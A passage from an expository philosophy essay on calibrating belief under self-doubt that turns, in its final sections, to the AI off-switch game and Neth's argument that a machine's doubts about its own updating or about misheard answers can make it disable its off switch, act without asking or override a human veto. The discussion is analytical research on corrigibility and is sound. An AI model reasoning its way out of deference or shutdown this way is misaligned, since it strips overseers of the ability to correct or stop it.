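When ε is 1/4, her best target is about 0.59. Aiming for 0.55, which compensates in full, is better than not compensating only if ε is above about 0.19. But some compensation helps however small ε is. If she aims slightly below 2/3 and doesn't overreact, her loss grows with the square of the adjustment, but if she does overreact, her gain is roughly proportional to the adjustment.

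This advice depends on how her plan affects her error. If she jumps to 0.9 whenever she overreacts, whatever she had planned, then aiming low makes her good updates worse without improving the bad ones, so she should aim for 2/3. Whether she should aim low also depends on the evidence. In the card experiments of Augenblick and colleagues, people underreacted to strong evidence, and someone with that tendency should aim high when the evidence is strong.

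### When the correction can also go wrong

Schoenfield assumes that hypoxia won't affect a pilot's ability to calibrate, and sets aside the possibility that it might. It could matter a great deal. Suppose Aisha plans to be 60% confident of her answer, but there is some chance m that she will forget the discount and feel 99% sure. If forgetting is unrelated to whether her answer is right, her expected error is

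0.24 + 0.152 × m.

This is still better than planning on 0.99. But if she could reliably ignore the calculation, her expected error would be 0.25, so ignoring it is the better plan if her chance of forgetting is above about 1 in 15. In general, a crude rule that an agent can't misapply may be better than a more accurate rule that she sometimes misapplies. To make sure she ignores the calculation, she might agree beforehand with someone on the ground that she won't act on any of her own fuel calculations once the altitude warning sounds, just as Ann can commit herself to a bet.

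She can estimate how each plan will turn out, including every way it might go wrong, and then compare the plans. She therefore doesn't need an endless series of rules, each correcting her misuse of the one before. In this example, her best target is still 0.6 if she uses the calculation at all, since a lower target would not make her less likely to forget.

Her estimates of her own reliability may be mistaken, but small mistakes do little harm because the loss from using the wrong figure is the square of the difference. If pilots at her altitude were really right 70% of the time, planning on 0.6 would add only 0.01 to the loss from the best plan. Forgetting the discount would do much more harm, because she would then plan on 0.99, which is far from 0.6.

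### What the dials support

A steadfaster can accept all these numbers and still deny that they bear on what Aisha should believe. The dials support the claim that she has enough fuel, and nothing about her brain changes how much is in the tank. Carr uses the term "level-splitters" for philosophers who treat uncertainty about one's own rationality as irrelevant to one's other beliefs.

Schoenfield's example of a sports fan gives some support to the view that a standard can apply to people who know they will probably fall short of it. Wishful thinking makes the fan a little overconfident about a result half the time, and fear of disappointment makes the fan underconfident the other half. The fan can't expect to form the credences that the evidence supports, but beliefs based on wishes or fears are still irrational.

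This is hard to combine with a realistic view of one's own reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, observe that taking both kinds of evidence at face value seems to make an agent irrationally incoherent. Aisha would be 99% sure that she has enough fuel while thinking that her calculation had a 40% chance of giving the wrong answer. The steadfaster may be right about what the dials support, but this can't guide Aisha, because a pilot who had miscalculated would also think she was following the dials. 60% is the better credence for her to use when deciding whether to fly on.

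Schoenfield has since become more doubtful about what accuracy can settle, and argues (2022) that no deliberation aimed at truth or accuracy can determine when to defer to a perspective that sets a doubted belief aside. If so, people who give up beliefs in cases like Aisha's can't explain why they shouldn't become sceptical about everything. This sceptical threat seems less serious when someone has a definite statistic about people in her situation and no reason to doubt her reading of it. It is harder to answer when the doubt extends to all her reasoning, including her reasoning about the statistic.

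### Being modest about modesty

In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen uses the name "Modest Believing" for the general principle behind calibrating, which is that rational degrees of confidence appropriately reflect evidence of the believer's own fallibility. The principle seems to undermine itself. Philosophers disagree so widely that two philosophers picked at random would probably differ on about half the questions in a survey of 100. Modest Believing is itself a controversial philosophical claim, so by its own standard nobody should be very confident of it. Someone who doubts the principle but keeps following it believes in a way she thinks may well be irrational, which is epistemic akrasia.

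Elga proposed in 2010 that the principle should make an exception for itself. Christensen finds this hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest. Philosophers arrive at theories of rationality by the same sort of thinking they use for other controversial questions, and it would be immodest to assume that this thinking works unusually well for theories of rationality.

Another defence appeals to expected accuracy. Modini, a beginner in philosophy, is 95% sure of one solution to Newcomb's problem. She lowers her credence to 75% when she learns how divided decision theorists are over the problem. More advanced students, whom she has reason to trust, then convince her that rational people stick to their own judgment and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She now thinks that 95% would have been the rational credence, but she stays at 75% because she expects it to be more accurate, and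 she would choose accuracy over rationality if she had to. She is also immodest in Lewis's sense, because she expects no particular rival credence to be more accurate than her own.

Christensen thinks this defence fails because a modest agent may also doubt his theory of accuracy. Armod is like Modini, except that the advanced students also persuade him that inaccuracy is plain distance from the truth. On that measure, his expected error is 0.375 with his credence of 0.75 but only 0.275 with a credence of 0.95. He can no longer defend 0.75 as more accurate, yet it seems as reasonable for him as it was for Modini. Many people also discount their opinions sensibly without having heard of squared error.

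Plain distance would also reverse the argument about Aisha, because planning on 0.99 would have an expected error of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for planning on 0.6. Schoenfield excludes this result by assuming a proper measure. That assumption is reasonable, since plain distance favours unjustified certainty, but Armod's 0.75 shouldn't depend on whether he has noticed that bias.

Christensen says he needs no such defence. Someone who has seen a die land on two in 1/6 of many rolls should be 1/6 confident that the next roll will be a two, whatever she thinks about accuracy, and even if she has never thought about it. Similarly, someone who learns that hypoxic people get a certain kind of calculation right 1/6 of the time should be about 1/6 confident in her own answer to such a calculation if she is hypoxic.

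Evidence that a belief is irrational usually calls for changing the belief, but Christensen attributes this to what else the evidence shows. For example, evidence of hypoxia suggests that your conclusion may be false, even if you have no concept of rationality. But when Armod becomes convinced that his credence is irrational because he deferred to other people, he learns nothing about Newcomb's problem.

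The reply works well for Armod because the theory he has come to accept doesn't connect rationality with getting things right. It would not work against every criticism of modesty. If the advanced students had shown him records in which people who deferred to divided experts did worse than people who kept their own opinions, he would have a reason to move back towards 0.95.

Philosophers still debate conciliationism, the view that people should lose confidence when their peers disagree with them. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that, like any view, it should be abandoned if it is almost certainly hopeless. Justin (2025) defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

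If Christensen is right, Aisha can stay at 0.6 even if experts on rationality tell her over the radio that calibrationism is false, because she learns nothing from this about her fuel or how well pilots calculate at her altitude. If they instead tell her that pilots at her altitude are right 90% of the time, she should move to 0.9.

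## Would a machine that doubts its own updating let people switch it off?

Aisha can protect herself from her own bad reasoning by letting someone on the ground overrule her. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers would like machines to accept being overruled too, and in particular to let people switch them off. Fitting an off button is not enough, because a machine with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it while it is off, and so has a reason to disable the button. One proposed remedy is to leave the machine unsure what people want, so that it can learn from their decision to switch it off. But Ann's case shows that an agent can have good reason to avoid learning something.

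### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an act that would be worth U to the person. It tries to maximize her utility, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

1. It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. The payoff is U.
2. It can switch itself off. The payoff is zero.
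3. It can defer, which means proposing the act and waiting. The payoff is U if she lets it go ahead and zero if she switches it off.

A rational person who knows U will approve the act if U is zero or more and veto it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the robot's other options. If the robot has some credence that U is positive and some that it is negative, deferring is strictly better. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

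p(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0) and p(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0),

where E stands for the robot's expectation. The robot would give up the first amount in expected benefits by switching itself off, and it would cause the second in expected harm by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", which is Good's theorem.

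*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the result with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book Alice an expensive hotel but doesn't know how much she would like it. Suppose Rob thinks every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely. Booking without asking is then worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

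If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Asking is still better, but only by 0.5, because it has just a 10% chance of preventing a mistake, and that mistake would leave Alice worse off by only 5 on average.

The theorem requires the person's decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting for her would give a mixture of acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to someone who might choose badly. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that underrates what it knows about people's preferences will be of little use to them.

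### Conditionalizing can be too hard to compute

Neth argues that the guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the machine is certain it will conditionalize. Like any physical system, a machine can malfunction. Neth adds that even a machine in perfect working order may not conditionalize exactly, because doing so can require too much computation.

In a classic 1990 result, Gregory Cooper showed that calculating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. These networks represent a set of uncertain quantities by recording how each depends directly on certain others. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found.

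Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that Bayesian networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose we want to know whether some combination of true and false for 100 statements meets a list of conditions. We can give each statement a probability of 1/2 and add a variable that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. That variable has a probability above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. So a method that could quickly calculate the probabilities in any network could also quickly solve any such puzzle, whereas checking every combination of 100 statements would take about 10³⁰ steps.

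Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists, but this depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, long considered an easier first step toward proving it.

Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993. The problem can be worse for continuous quantities. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct a computable probability distribution whose conditional probabilities no program can calculate, however long it runs.

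These results are about the hardest cases. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximation method for networks whose probabilities are not too extreme, and Ackerman and colleagues show that conditional probabilities become computable when measurements contain a suitable kind of random noise. In the hotel example, conditionalizing is trivial, because after a "yes" Rob should just treat every value from 0 to 60 as equally likely. So the results give a machine with a complicated model of the world good reason to doubt that it will always conditionalize exactly, but they don't show that it will misread a simple veto.

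As with Ann, even a small doubt removes the guarantee, though the machine may never face a choice where the doubt matters. Neth also notes that maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable. A machine that can't reliably conditionalize may therefore also be unreliable at working out whether it should ask.

### What a bad update would do to Rob

Suppose Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself whether to book. It has credence ε that it will respond wrongly to one of the two answers. Assume, as in Ann's case, that whether Rob makes this error is unrelated to how much Alice would like the hotel, given her answer.

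| Rob's possible error | Value of asking, if U is between −40 and 60 | Value of asking, if U is between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Books although Alice said no | 18 − 8ε | 40.5 − 0.5ε |
| Doesn't book although Alice said yes | 18 − 18ε | 40.5 − 40.5ε |
| *Value of booking without asking* | *10* | *40* |

If the only risk Rob sees is that it might ignore a "no", it still has no reason to avoid asking, because at worst it will book the hotel, as it would have done without asking. But Alice can't rely on her veto, since Rob may ignore it. If Rob might wrongly give up the booking after a "yes", asking is worse than not asking once ε is above about 44% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

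Rob could also overreact to a "yes" if it had a more drastic option, such as booking the hotel for a month. Suppose that, by its present credences, the month would be worth −70 even if Alice said "yes" to a shorter stay. If Rob has credence ε that a "yes" will make it book the month, then when U is between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 60ε. That is less than the 10 from booking at once if ε is above about 13%. The month plays the same role as Ann's large bet, which she would make only after a bad update.

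Rob can make any of these errors only if it has a choice to make after hearing the answer. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, the person decides what happens. If Alice's "no" cuts Rob's power, it doesn't matter what Rob would have concluded from it. Asking is then worth 18 or 40.5 whatever ε is, just as Ann's bet through a computer was worth the same however likely she was to overreact.

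A machine's doubt about its own updating therefore undermines the guarantee only if the machine keeps the final decision. If the veto takes effect automatically, the same doubt can give the machine a reason to prefer the veto to hearing the answer and then choosing. Neth accepts in a note that aversion to information matters only on the reading where Rob still has to choose after hearing the answer, and that when the answer takes effect automatically, the threat to deference comes from misleading answers.

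### A misheard answer

Neth's argument about misleading answers applies even to a machine that is certain it will conditionalize. Rob might mishear Alice over a noisy line, or Alice might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically.

Suppose Rob has to act on the answer it receives, and there is a probability δ that this answer is the wrong one, however much or little Alice would like the hotel. If U is between −40 and 60, deferring is worth 18 when the answer is right. When it is wrong, Rob books only the hotels she would dislike, which is worth 0.4 × −20, or −8. The value of deferring is therefore

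18 × (1 − δ) − 8 × δ = 18 − 26δ,

which is below 10 once δ exceeds about 31%. If U is between −10 and 90, the value is 40.5 − 41δ, and booking without asking is better once δ exceeds about 1.2%. The more confident Rob is that Alice will like the hotel, the lower this threshold becomes. For any positive chance of error, some degree of confidence would therefore make Rob refuse to defer.

Good's theorem still holds here because it is about learning and then choosing freely. With δ at 2% and U between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing the answer and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever Alice seemed to say. After an apparent "no", Rob would be about 84% confident that she didn't want the hotel, but booking would still be worth about 2.8, since she would lose only 5 on average if she disliked it and gain 45 if she liked it. A machine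 can therefore value information about people's preferences and still override what they tell it.

The 1.2% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that errors are equally likely whatever is at stake, which fits a noisy line better than it fits human misjudgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when she has little to gain or lose. If Alice approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/5)), she would wrongly reject a hotel worth 5 to her about 27% of the time, but one worth 20 only about 2% of the time. If U is between −10 and 90, she would make the wrong decision about 6% of the time overall, but deferring would be worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking.

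Neth agrees that if Alice's answer is unreliable enough, it is rational for Rob to ignore it given his prior, but points out that this looks reasonable to the rest of us only if the prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, but giving the machine a good prior about what people want may be just as hard. The problem is more serious when the stakes are higher. In another of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough that people would accept this, and doubted that it would understand their answer, it could go ahead without asking.

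### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that deference can also fail when neither side doubts its reasoning. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks first, she should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always defer and the average would be 2.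 But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or letting the assistant send more messages, sometimes makes the best policy defer less.

### How much the loss of the guarantee matters

Neth's paper shows that a machine's uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee that it will defer, but it doesn't show that machines will usually refuse. A machine with a small doubt about its updating may still gain from asking in every decision it faces. In any of the examples above, Rob gains from asking if U is between −40 and 60 and ε is 1%.

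Neth gives two reasons to worry anyway. A single refusal could be catastrophic if the machine did something irreversible, and refusals may not be rare, because people often send misleading signals about their preferences. The second reason supports the argument about misheard answers much better than the argument about updating. Neth does not estimate how often a machine's doubts about its own updating would make asking harmful, and the frequency depends on the machine's errors and options.

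Both the guarantee and Neth's counterexamples to it rest on the assumption that the machine maximizes expected utility. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. So the hotel calculations don't show how a particular language model would respond to an off switch. Dropping the assumption doesn't restore the guarantee, since agents who are averse to risk or have imprecise credences may also avoid free information.

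In other designs, deference doesn't depend on what the machine expects to learn. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a strict ranking of goals in which keeping the off switch usable comes before the machine's task. A machine with that ranking would have a reason to preserve the switch even if it expected to misread the person's answer. But it would still have to judge which acts might disable the switch, and a bad update could distort that judgment too.
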